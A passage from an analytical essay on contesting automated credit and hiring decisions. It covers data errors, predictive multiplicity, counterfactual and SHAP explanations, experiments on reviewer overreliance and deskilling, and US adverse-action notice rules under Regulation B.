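The repaid debt on Ruth's file is a data error. Other files contain duplicate entries, an outdated job, or court records about someone else with the same name. Correcting the file changes the decision only if the new score is above the threshold, so Ruth needs to see her data and have the bank rerun the model on the corrected version.

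Overlooked facts are true and relevant, but the model has no input for them. A student flagged for cheating by a program might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts of the essay. An applicant who scores 0.78 might have a signed contract for a better-paid job that the bank's form didn't ask about. The facts the bank had justified the refusal, but the contract may change that. The bank usually has no model that includes the contract, so nobody can calculate a new score. The applicant has to argue that the contract raises her chance of repaying by more than two percentage points, and the result depends on negotiation.

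Freiesleben and colleagues support considering such facts with a theorem that if a bank's estimates are as good as its information allows, more information never increases the expected number of decisions that turn out wrong. This is true at a threshold of 0.5 but can fail at others. Suppose 100 applicants all have a 0.82 chance of repaying. A bank with a threshold of 0.80 approves them all, and 18 default. The bank then learns something that divides them into 50 with a 0.90 chance and 50 with a 0.74 chance. It approves the first group, of whom 5 default, and refuses the second, of whom 37 would have repaid, so 42 decisions turn out wrong instead of 18.

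The bank is still better off. A threshold of 0.80 implies that one default costs it as much as losing four good borrowers. On that scale, its losses fall from 72 to 57. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds for the bank's costs, but not for the number of people the bank misjudges. In this example, all the extra mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid.

Applicants also choose which facts to send. Someone with a new contract will mention it, but Paul probably would not have told his lender that his employer was closing. A bank that accepts extra evidence has to allow for what applicants leave out.

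### When equally good models disagree

The third kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity. Building a model involves many choices, and some of them are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose a bank repeats its whole procedure 100 times with different choices and keeps only models that perform well enough. For one applicant, 35 of the models approve the loan and 65 refuse it. If she should have been approved, the 65 are wrong. If she should have been refused, the 35 are wrong. Either way, at least 35 percent of the models misjudge her. In general,

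chance that a randomly chosen model misjudges her ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse).

The bound is 0.35 in this case and can never exceed 0.5. It depends on several assumptions:

- The applicant's file is correct.
- The 100 models are a random sample of those the bank's procedure could have produced.
- The bank has no good reason to think that the model it actually used is better than the others.

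The figure is also an estimate from only 100 models, so the true share that approve could easily be anywhere from about 26 to 44 percent.

The bound describes a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what that model decides, so it does not mean that the applicant's refusal has at least a 35 percent chance of being wrong. Once the bank's model has refused her, the refusal is wrong only if she should have been approved, and most of the equally good models also refused her, which suggests that she should not have been. If 65 models had approved her and the bank had used one of the other 35, her case would be much stronger but the bound would still be 0.35, so she would learn more from the number of models that approved her than from the bound.

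Even if all 100 models refused her, making the bound zero, the refusal could still be wrong, because the models learned from the same past loans and could share the same mistake. This is a serious possibility where the bank has always refused people like her and so has never seen how they repay.

The reason the models disagree also matters. If their estimates all lie between 0.78 and 0.82, she is a borderline applicant, as some applicants will be under any threshold. If the estimates range from 0.50 to 0.95, the bank can tell little from its data about people like her, and it has a good reason to look for more information before it decides.

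Buijsman objected that an applicant can always find some model that would have approved her. A random sample largely answers this, because neither she nor the bank picks the models. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to assemble the sample without looking at the applicant's details and to report any disagreement among the models to her. They think the disagreement can be enough to reverse a refusal. That seems too strong in the 35-to-65 case, because a bank that reversed every such refusal would be following the minority of its models. The disagreement seems a better reason for someone to look at the application again.

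Ruth needs her file, a way to rerun it and a chance to send in more information. A bank can provide all three without explaining how its model works, but an explanation can help her see where to look for a mistake.

### Which mistakes a counterfactual reveals

Huang and Grote instead start with ways a decision can go wrong and ask whether a counterfactual explanation would expose each one.

| What went wrong | Does a counterfactual reveal it? | What else the person may need |
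|---|---|---|
| The decision depended on race or another forbidden factor | Yes, if it varies that factor or the right combination of factors | Evidence about what a test score or other measure reflects |
| A pattern that holds for most people does not hold for this person | Sometimes, if it happens to concern that pattern | Knowledge of the subject |
| The data were false or out of date, or someone used the wrong formula | Only by luck | A copy of the data and the figures calculated from them |

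The case for counterfactuals is strongest when a decision was discriminatory. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had been white, but also with one more year of experience. A program that looks for the smallest change might report only the missing year, and an employer who wanted to hide the discrimination would welcome that. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji may rely on the counterfactual about race even if it isn't the smallest change, because race should not have affected the decision at all.

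Ruling out discrimination can take many counterfactuals, because changing one characteristic at a time can miss it. A rejected job applicant who is a woman and isn't white might still have been rejected if only her sex or only her race had been different, but hired if she had been a white man. With one alternative for each characteristic, there are seven combinations to test for three characteristics and 31 for five.

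Several employers rejected Kyle Behm after a personality test. Learning that a higher score would have got him an interview would have helped him challenge the rejections, but he would also have had to show that his bipolar disorder lowered his score and did not stop him from doing the job. He had reports from earlier jobs that could help show he was able to do the work, but another applicant with the same score might have had none.

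In the second row of the table, the model is reliable in general but wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital program that predicts chronic fatigue. It rates Yaojun as high risk, with the counterfactual that he would not be if he ate meat. That makes sense for most people, since vegan diets often contain less iron and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. He can tell from the counterfactual which part of the prediction to dispute, if he knows enough about diet, anaemia and his own illness to see the connection.

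From the counterfactual, Yaojun can tell which overlooked fact to bring up. Someone who received only a risk score might never think to mention thalassemia. This is probably the best case for using explanations to help correct decisions, because the explanation leads to evidence about the person's own case instead of being that evidence.

### Letting people question the model

Since no program can determine which counterfactual a person needs, Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own. A rejected applicant could change details of her application, up to a fixed number of times, and see what the model would have decided. Behm could have tested the effects of both his personality score and his race. An employer would also find it harder to hide an embarrassing explanation by choosing a harmless one.

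Freiesleben and colleagues recommend much the same thing for correcting data, although the two papers use different standards of evidence. In Ruth's case, it would be enough to ask whether the model would approve her without the repaid debt.

The number of questions is limited because someone with enough answers could copy the model or infer private information about the people in its training data. But the limit also forces people to choose what to ask. Someone with ten questions could test all seven combinations of three characteristics and have three questions left for everything else. Huang and Grote suggest either testing the most likely explanations first or spreading the questions across different kinds of information, such as personal characteristics and finances.

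Many people contesting a decision wouldn't know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows everything about her daily life except which part is causing the pain. A good doctor asks the right questions, and Huang and Grote want case workers to do the same. They admit that this would be expensive. Questions also help people who want to game the system, and those best able to do that are often already well off. Huang and Grote don't say how much cost would be reasonable.

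### What a true explanation reveals about other cases

Questions put directly to the model have an advantage over SHAP or LIME, because the answers are the model's actual decisions. A post-hoc explanation can be calculated perfectly and still tell people very little. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define the problem in three steps:

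1. Take all the models that a bank might be using, and keep those that would give Ruth the score she got.
2. Among these, keep only the models that would also give her the same explanation.
3. Ask whether the remaining models could still treat any finite group of other applicants in every way that was possible before.

An explanation is uninformative if it doesn't let Ruth rule out anything about how the bank's model treats other cases. By this definition, SHAP attributions are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can treat other applicants in almost any way without changing Ruth's attributions. The same is true of additive models if each curve can be as jagged as the developer likes. Having explanations for any finite number of applicants doesn't help.

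A sufficiently irregular model could approve Ruth if her debt were $2,000 lower but refuse her if it were $2,100 lower. If she learned only that the bank would have approved her at $2,000 lower, she would naturally assume that $2,100 lower would also have been enough.

The explanation becomes informative if she also knows that the model is fairly simple. Suppose the bank tells her that her estimate would have been 0.83 with $2,000 less debt, and guarantees that a $500 change in debt never moves the estimate by more than 0.01. She then knows that any debt less than $1,500 away from that lower amount would also have passed, if nothing else changed. A limit on the depth of a decision tree also makes explanations informative, as does a guarantee that a counterfactual is the smallest change that works, since every smaller change must then leave the decision as it was. But the programs that find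 counterfactuals rarely provide that guarantee.

This test is demanding because it counts only what people can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for finding faults in software even when they fail this test. The result is also more damaging for recourse than for contesting decisions. Someone who pays off debt and applies again will have a different income and a longer credit history by then, so she has to assume that the explanation still holds for a slightly different application. Kenji doesn't need that assumption, because the fact that he would have been hired if he were white is enough for a complaint, even if it doesn't show how the model treats anyone else.

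### Similar accuracy, different reasons

An explanation also depends on which model the bank chose. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five common kinds of model on 24 datasets. Four used decision trees and one was logistic regression, and their average accuracy ranged from 79 to 83 percent. For cases where all five made the same prediction, Thackshanaramana used SHAP to rank the features and measured the correlation between the rankings in 93,510 pairs.

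| Pairs compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two tree-based models | 0.68 |
| A tree-based model and logistic regression | 0.42 |

In 35 percent of all pairs, the correlation was below 0.5. In 77 percent, the two models differed on at least one of the three most important features. In data about defendants in Broward County, a high-risk prediction was attributed mainly to prior convictions in one of the tree-based models and mainly to age in logistic regression.

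Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to what each kind of model can represent. Trees can give a feature more weight when another feature has a certain value, which ordinary logistic regression can't do. A second experiment was meant to rule out chance differences in training. Two versions of the same tree-based model, trained from different random seeds, produced identical rankings, while the correlation between that model and logistic regression was only 0.37. But with default settings this software uses no randomness, so the two versions were probably the same model, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

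The size of the gap between the two kinds of pair is also uncertain. Thackshanaramana calculated SHAP values with one method for trees and another for logistic regression, which may have widened the gap. When LIME replaced SHAP on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

These disagreements don't show that any of the explanations were false, because each describes a different model. A defendant who wants to contest a decision needs to know about the model the court used. But treating the explanation as a fact about the defendant is dangerous. If another model would have reached the same result for different reasons, disproving one reason may not change much. A company that can choose between similarly accurate models can also choose the one with the least embarrassing reasons. In a dataset on incomes, for example, sex was among the main features for logistic regression but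 not for the tree-based model, so an auditor who read only the tree's explanations might have missed it.

Thackshanaramana suggests comparing the explanations of several models before sending one, and having a person review the case when the explanations differ too much. This would identify cases where the explanation depends heavily on the choice of model, but it would not show which explanation was good.

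A more basic problem is that the reasons a language model writes for its decision may not describe what produced it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that such explanations contain some real information on average, but a rejected applicant needs to know whether her own is accurate. If the model's stated reason is that she has never managed anyone, she could test it by adding management experience to her application and submitting it again. A changed decision would support the stated reason, but an unchanged one would be harder to interpret, because the reason might be false or the model might have left out a second one.

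### Explanations and the decision to appeal

People also have to want to challenge a decision, and an explanation may make them less willing to. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants then rated their trust and their intention to appeal on seven-point scales.

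| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel respected. This fits Kolarova and Schmude's observation that people treat a system's behaviour as expressing the intentions of the institution that uses it.

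The explanations may have given people good reason for this acceptance. People who understand why they lost have less reason to suspect a mistake, and they save themselves and the court a pointless appeal. Philosophers who think people are owed reasons could add that feeling respected matters in itself. Alternatively, the explanations may have made people trust a ruling that might have been wrong, as *The Case Against Explainability* warns.

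The published averages don't show whether explanations help people overturn wrong decisions, because they don't separate right rulings from wrong ones. Suppose 100 people receive a right ruling and 100 receive a wrong one, and 60 in each group would appeal without an explanation. Explanations could reduce the total from 120 appeals to 80 in two very different ways.

| | No explanation | Earned acceptance | Misplaced trust |
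|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against right rulings | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Appeals against wrong rulings | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Share of appeals that are justified | 50% | 75% | 50% |

If explanations lead people to accept only correct decisions, those with good cases still appeal, and a larger share of appeals succeed. But if people also trust explanations of wrong decisions, 20 people with good cases give up. A court whose judges are good at recognising mistakes could tell which had happened by checking whether its reversal rate rose after it began giving explanations.

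A general description of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as an account of the recommendation itself, which lowered it by 0.93. This suggests misplaced trust, because a general description contains nothing about the person's own case and so can't help her judge whether the court got it wrong. Her trust could still be reasonable if the description gave real evidence that the process was reliable, such as error rates, rather than merely sounding reassuring.

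Even with an explanation, people in the experiment still leaned slightly towards appealing on average. But they were only saying what they would do in an imagined case. A real appeal takes money and time, and a real loss might make people angrier. A refused borrower may also behave differently from someone who has lost in court, since she can often apply to another bank instead.

Still, the result matters for the argument that explained systems improve over time. In the two-lender example, the explained system pulled ahead mainly because its lender learned from individual mistakes which rules to repair. If explanations persuade some wrongly refused applicants not to complain, the lender will hear about fewer of those mistakes. If Ruth reads a clear and polite letter about her level of debt and decides the bank must be right, nobody will find the false entry in her file.

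## Whether unexplained accuracy makes human reviewers dependent

Ruth's lender refused her without human review. Other organisations ask an employee to check the software's recommendations, sometimes because the law requires it. If the argument about dependence is correct, an employee checking software that is usually right but never gives reasons gradually becomes less useful as a check.

A loan officer who uses a model might put less effort into each file, fail to notice when the model starts making more mistakes, or lose the skill to judge an application without it. These problems don't always occur together, since an officer who skims every file may still judge one well when she has to.

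If officers become dependent because nobody gives them reasons, the lender can solve the problem by adding explanations. But if they become dependent because the model is usually right, an equally accurate scorecard will make them about as dependent.

### How hard reviewers work

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters 44 job applications each and asked them to decide, based only on mathematical ability, whom to interview for a software engineering job. He built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew which candidates were good enough, including those the recruiters rejected.

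He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three algorithms, which were right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or 100 percent of the time. He told them how accurate their algorithm was, but they received no reasons for its recommendations. Recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications, and he analysed their decisions on the other 32. Each algorithm's figure in the table is the average for recruiters who worked alone plus his estimate of that algorithm's effect.

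| Algorithm | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Right decisions | Score that also counts confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72% | 7.08 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 | 75% | 7.37 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74% | 7.16 |
| Always right | 85% | 19 | 85% | 7.84 |

This experiment doesn't prove that recruiters did worse with the better algorithm, though people often cite it as proof. The difference in correct decisions was only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The gap was larger on the score that rewarded recruiters for being confident when they were right, but it was only borderline statistically significant.

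The difference in time is much clearer, but it arose because recruiters with the weaker algorithm worked more than usual, perhaps because they expected to find mistakes. Recruiters with the 85 percent algorithm spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no help.

Dell'Acqua explains the difference with a mathematical model. In a simplified version, a recruiter checks an application only if the algorithm has more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong. She therefore checks every application with the 75 percent accurate algorithm and none with the 85 percent accurate one. If checking always reveals the right answer, she makes no mistakes with the weaker algorithm and 15 in every 100 with the better one. In the experiment, however, recruiters who worked alone were right only 72 percent of the time, so extra effort would have helped much less.

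Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better algorithm would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had always followed it. On Dell'Acqua's averages, they overruled it on about 26 of every 100 applications and made 74 or 75 right decisions. They must therefore have corrected roughly 8 of its 15 mistakes and wrongly overruled it roughly 18 times. They overrelied on it by accepting about half of its mistakes, but they lost more accuracy by distrusting it when it was right.

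Nobody in the experiment received explanations, so a lack of them can't account for the difference in effort between the groups. The difference must come from the algorithms' accuracy or from how Dell'Acqua described them. Collins notes that the descriptions differed in more than the percentage. Recruiters read that the company was "very pleased" with the results of one algorithm and "pleased" with those of the other. We also don't know whether explanations would have made anyone work harder.

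### Noticing when a system gets worse

Dell'Acqua kept each algorithm's accuracy constant, so he couldn't test whether recruiters would notice a decline. The psychologist Nicolas Spatola came closer to testing this in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (2024). He compared three kinds of help from a chatbot: instructions for doing the task, answers alone, and both together. He later made the chatbot's guidance wrong. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he reports that people relied more on the chatbot over time when its help was designed for immediate efficiency, especially when it gave direct answers. This reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors.

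This supports the premise that people who never learned how to reach an answer are slow to notice when the answers go wrong. But Spatola's instructions were closer to a lending manual than to a list of the factors that lowered Ruth's score, because they didn't explain the chatbot's answers. An officer who knows the manual can work out her own answer and compare it with the model's. If she had only the list, she would have to start from the model's assessment of the case.

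Reduced effort also makes a decline in a model's accuracy harder to notice. Suppose a loan officer handles 100 files a week and the model's error rate rises from 5 to 15 percent. If she properly checks 50 files and recognises every error in them, she will find about 7 or 8 errors a week instead of 2 or 3. If she checks only 10, she can expect to find 1.5 instead of 0.5, and in about one week in five she will find none. The decline may also affect only a small group, such as self-employed applicants. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, published in AI Frontiers, warns that average gains from working with AI can hide rare but severe failures of this kind.

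People are not very good at telling an automated system's right answers from its wrong ones. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's suggestions adopted them 77 percent of the time when the model was right and 61 percent when it was wrong.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a similar weakness in professionals who make hiring and lending decisions. Its 2025 report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, describes an experiment with about 1,400 of them in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so human review did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the software.

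These are the right people to study, and the result should worry anyone who relies on them to catch a biased model. But the experiment compared two systems, not one system before and after a decline, and it didn't compare explained with unexplained recommendations. The interviews suggest that reviewers might also let a biased recommendation stand because they don't think it is their job to stop it.

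An organisation can test whether its own staff depend too much on a system. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that an investigator deliberately make the system give wrong answers and see who accepts them. A lender could add invented applications to an officer's queue, each with a recommendation that clearly contradicts the lender's policy. The lender would know the right answer in advance, which it seldom does for real applicants, and nobody would lose a loan if the officer missed the error. The drill would find officers who had stopped checking, but it would not show why they had stopped.

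### Skill after the help has gone

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, tested what people can do after an AI stops helping them. They analysed 132 adults who solved puzzles that involved using clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone for at least eight minutes at the start and again at the end. In the 20 minutes between, one group still worked alone, while people in the other two could ask a simulated AI for help once per puzzle.

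For one of these groups, the AI revealed the correct position of one object, and for the other it revealed three. It was never wrong. Asking for help reduced the score for a solved puzzle by a fifth of a point. Everyone saw the full solution after every puzzle, so people could learn with or without asking for help.

The main measure was the number of objects a person placed correctly per minute. While the AI was available, people who could get three positions from it did better than the group without help, though this difference was only suggestive. Once the AI was gone, the two groups did about equally well. People who could get only one position gained nothing while they had help and did worse afterwards, but this difference was also not significant by the usual standard.

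The results look worse for people who often asked for help. Wu and colleagues matched 24 people who asked on more than 40 percent of the puzzles with people who started out equally well and never asked.

| Final phase, without help | Objects placed correctly (out of 6) | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Asked often | 4.15 | 116 |
| Never asked | 4.99 | 78 |

People who had asked only occasionally did about as well as those who never asked. But people chose how often to ask, and someone who was learning slowly would have had more reason to ask, so slow learning may have caused some of the reliance rather than the reverse. The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and it gives much weaker evidence of harm.

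Most participants also got better at the puzzles during the hour, so the experiment is about how much skill people gain, not how much they lose. Its results apply more to a trainee loan officer who has a model from her first day than to an officer with twenty years' experience.

The more informative AI revealed more of the answer without giving reasons, so the study also doesn't test explanations. On average, the extra information didn't make people perform worse later. But it widened the gap between those who had started well and those who had started badly, and the weaker group asked for help sooner and more often. After using the more informative AI, the weaker participants were also more convinced than the stronger ones that they had found a strategy.

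A longer study at MIT found an actual decline. Sanya Mansoor reports in *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* that researchers followed 67 people for four weeks and asked them whether news headlines and images were real. According to the MIT Media Lab, a chatbot's help raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but without it they ended up 15 percent worse than at the start. The lab's *Your Brain on AI* adds that roughly a quarter of them felt they had improved. Organisations that ask reviewers whether they could still manage alone may therefore get wrong answers.

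The chatbot's style seemed to affect how well people later did without it. MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that people did better if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, although this slowed them down at first. Like Spatola's instructions, the questions involved people in reaching the answer.

The best-known field evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for detecting polyps. They looked only at the 1,443 examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

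A fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if the software caused it, but the study was observational. The patients whom doctors examined without the software may have differed between the two periods. The centres also carried out far more colonoscopies in total after adopting the software, so doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The study gives good reason to suspect that skilled professionals can lose skill quickly, but a trial that randomly assigned doctors to use the software would be much more convincing.

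### Reasons that make people more trusting

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, compared answers with and without reasons more directly. They gave 559 people ten reasoning questions of the kind American law schools use for admissions and required them to consult a chatbot on each one. One group saw only the chatbot's answer, and a second saw the answer with a summary of its reasoning. A third saw the full reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a language model produces before it answers, and had to press a button to see the answer.

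The researchers chose questions on which the chatbot was right only half the time. Someone who always followed it would therefore score 5 out of 10, and someone who could recognise its mistakes would do much better.

| What people saw | Right answers | Right answers they thought they had | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
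| Full reasoning, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The summaries made people trust the chatbot more without helping them get more answers right. This is the fairest comparison, because both groups used the same model, GPT-5. The full reasoning came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, which did equally well on these questions, but its mistakes may have sounded more or less plausible than GPT-5's. The lower score in that group could therefore be due to the length of the reasoning, the way the model wrote, or the extra step before the answer.

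Participants' own accounts help explain why giving reasons had so little effect. In the full-reasoning group, 35 percent said they had mainly taken their answers from the chatbot, and 21 percent said they had worked out their own answer before comparing it with the chatbot's. In the group shown summaries, the figures were 28 and 29 percent. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that people treated fluent reasoning as a sign of quality instead of examining it.

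In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and her colleagues report a similar finding from a field experiment on a task closer to hiring. They asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 proposals from new ventures. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

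Evaluators followed the AI more often when it gave reasons, and its influence was strongest when it recommended rejection. Lane and her colleagues then compared the decisions with experts' detailed assessments. Evaluators screened proposals better with the AI than alone, whether or not it gave reasons, and the reasons did not improve their decisions further. Tentative evidence suggests that the reasons also led evaluators to reject more of the promising proposals. If so, the explanations made wrong rejections harder to catch, which is the opposite of what the argument for explained errors requires.

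*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier experiments and reports that when people and an AI were about equally good at a task, explanations tended to make people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Researchers had reduced overreliance by forcing people to think, for example by making them wait before they saw an explanation. But this also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers, and they liked these versions least.

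### When checking is easier than deciding

Vasconcelos and colleagues think the misuse of explanations is avoidable. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of being wrong, and that many earlier explanations saved them no effort. For example, one system estimated the calories in a photographed meal and listed the ingredients as its explanation. To check the estimate from that list, people had to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which was about as hard as judging the whole meal.

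To test this idea, they asked people to find the way out of a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes, which took much more work to solve alone, it reduced overreliance. When the AI instead described the path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong exits than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation.

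In a small follow-up, none of the 15 participants who saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent, which suggests that overreliance depends partly on how much effort people choose to make.

The difficulty of checking an explanation could reconcile most of the results. Following a chatbot's argument about a law school question takes about as much thought as answering the question. It is easy to read an AI's reasons for rejecting a new venture, but hard to find out whether they are good enough. In both cases, the explanation makes the answer more persuasive without making it easier to test.

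A maze is an unusually favourable case, however, because a path that crosses a wall is certainly wrong. Some lending mistakes are similarly clear. If the explanation for Ruth's lowered score is an unpaid debt, and her file contains a receipt, an officer can see the problem in a minute. But if the explanation is a short credit history, the officer can confirm only that the history is short, not that it justifies the size of the penalty. Explanations should therefore help officers catch false records and forbidden factors much more than mistaken predictions.

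The officer also needs an incentive to check. A lender that expects her to clear 100 files a day and never notices a wrongful refusal gives her an incentive closer to the one-cent bonus. Spatola makes the same point about public agencies, where time pressure and productivity targets can lead reviewers to approve decisions routinely.

### Accuracy or missing reasons

None of these experiments varied both how accurate a system was and whether it gave reasons. A direct test would repeat Dell'Acqua's experiment with four groups of recruiters, who would receive either the 75 or the 85 percent algorithm, with or without an explanation they could easily check. If recruiters again spent less time when using the more accurate algorithm, and explanations made no difference, accuracy would be the main cause. If explanations removed that difference in time, the lack of reasons would matter more than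 accuracy.

The evidence so far suggests that accuracy, or at least a reputation for it, can by itself reduce reviewers' effort. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people with AI, credits this idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that operators of a more reliable system get less practice and so become less able to step in when it fails. Her argument does not depend on whether the operators understand the system.

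In the colonoscopy study, polyp-detection software marked suspicious spots on the screen, and doctors looked at each one and decided for themselves. They didn't need to know how the software found a spot, because checking it is far easier than searching the whole bowel. By the standard of Vasconcelos and colleagues, this is close to ideal. If the software caused the decline, it was because doctors got less practice at searching, and a fuller explanation of each spot would not have given them more practice.

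Explanations that are easy to check may keep reviewers alert and help them notice some failures, but they probably can't preserve a skill that people no longer use. To keep the skill, people need to do some of the work themselves. Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking users what they think before showing them the AI's reasoning or answer. An organisation could also have its staff decide some cases without help, whether the model is opaque or a scorecard.

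Practicing without the system leads to more mistakes when the system is more accurate than the people. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications a year and has an algorithm that is right 85 percent of the time. If its recruiters judge 500 of the applications alone and are right 72 percent of the time, as in Dell'Acqua's experiment, the employer will make about 65 more mistakes than if it had followed the algorithm throughout. Someone who puts accuracy first could accept these mistakes to keep the recruiters in practice, since the employer may need them if the algorithm's accuracy ever falls below theirs. But in the meantime, the mistakes harm the applicants whom the recruiters misjudge.

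## Credit decisions and the duty to state reasons

If no employee checks a refusal for mistakes, or the employee who checks it misses one, the applicant may be the only person left who can find it. American lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit.

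The act bans discrimination in lending, and Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. Congress also wanted applicants to learn how to improve their credit. A Senate report added that applicants could "rectify the mistake" if the lender had acted on wrong information.

### What an American lender must write

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sets out the details in Regulation B and its official commentary. A lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low.

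According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, so if the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for her low score, the letter must mention it. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

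A letter to Ruth that listed only "existing debt" could therefore be lawful. It wouldn't tell her which debt the lender meant, how large it was or how many points she lost for it.

### Turning points into reasons

The commentary describes two ways to choose reasons from a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below that average.

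Suppose Ruth's score of 1.27 in log-odds comes from four factors, and the lender requires more than 1.39.

| Factor | Ruth | Average, narrow passes | Ruth's shortfall | Average, all applicants | Ruth's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Length of credit history | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.55 | 0.35 | None | 0.40 | None |
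| Time in current job | 0.42 | 0.30 | None | 0.35 | None |
| Total | 1.27 | 1.40 | | 1.50 | |

Debt comes first under one method and credit history under the other, and the lender may use either. But the shortfalls under the second method, 0.25 and 0.20, are so close that the lender would struggle to argue that debt was not also a principal reason. A letter giving both reasons would point Ruth towards the mistake whichever method the lender used.

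A complex model has no such table, because the effect of a debt may depend on everything else in the file. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the first two, but it is unclear what that means for a model that does not assign points to each factor. Lenders can instead use feature attributions, such as the method that Nair and colleagues described at Wells Fargo, but must then choose how to group the inputs.

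Suppose Ruth's debt affects five inputs: her total debt, her number of open accounts, her largest balance, her monthly repayments and the share of her credit limits she is using. If the shortfall of 0.30 is spread evenly, each input accounts for 0.06, and credit history ranks first with 0.15. The lender can prevent this by adding together the amounts for related inputs before ranking them. But someone has to decide which inputs belong together, and a model's hundreds of inputs can be grouped in many ways.

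### Complexity as an excuse

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders whose models were too complex for them to identify why they had refused an applicant. It concluded that these lenders still had to give specific and accurate reasons, so they could not lawfully use a model that prevented this. Not understanding their own methods was no defence. The circular didn't ban post-hoc explanations, but it warned that they only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which might be impossible for some models.

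A lender could partly test the reasons it gives by rescoring refused applicants with every factor named in their letters improved. If Ruth's debt points rose to the average for applicants who narrowly passed, for example, she would score 1.57 and get the loan. If most applicants would still be refused, the letters must omit something.

Regulation B includes sample letters with a checklist of common reasons, and some lenders might simply choose the closest match. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said this was not enough if the listed reasons did not accurately and specifically describe why the lender had made its decision.

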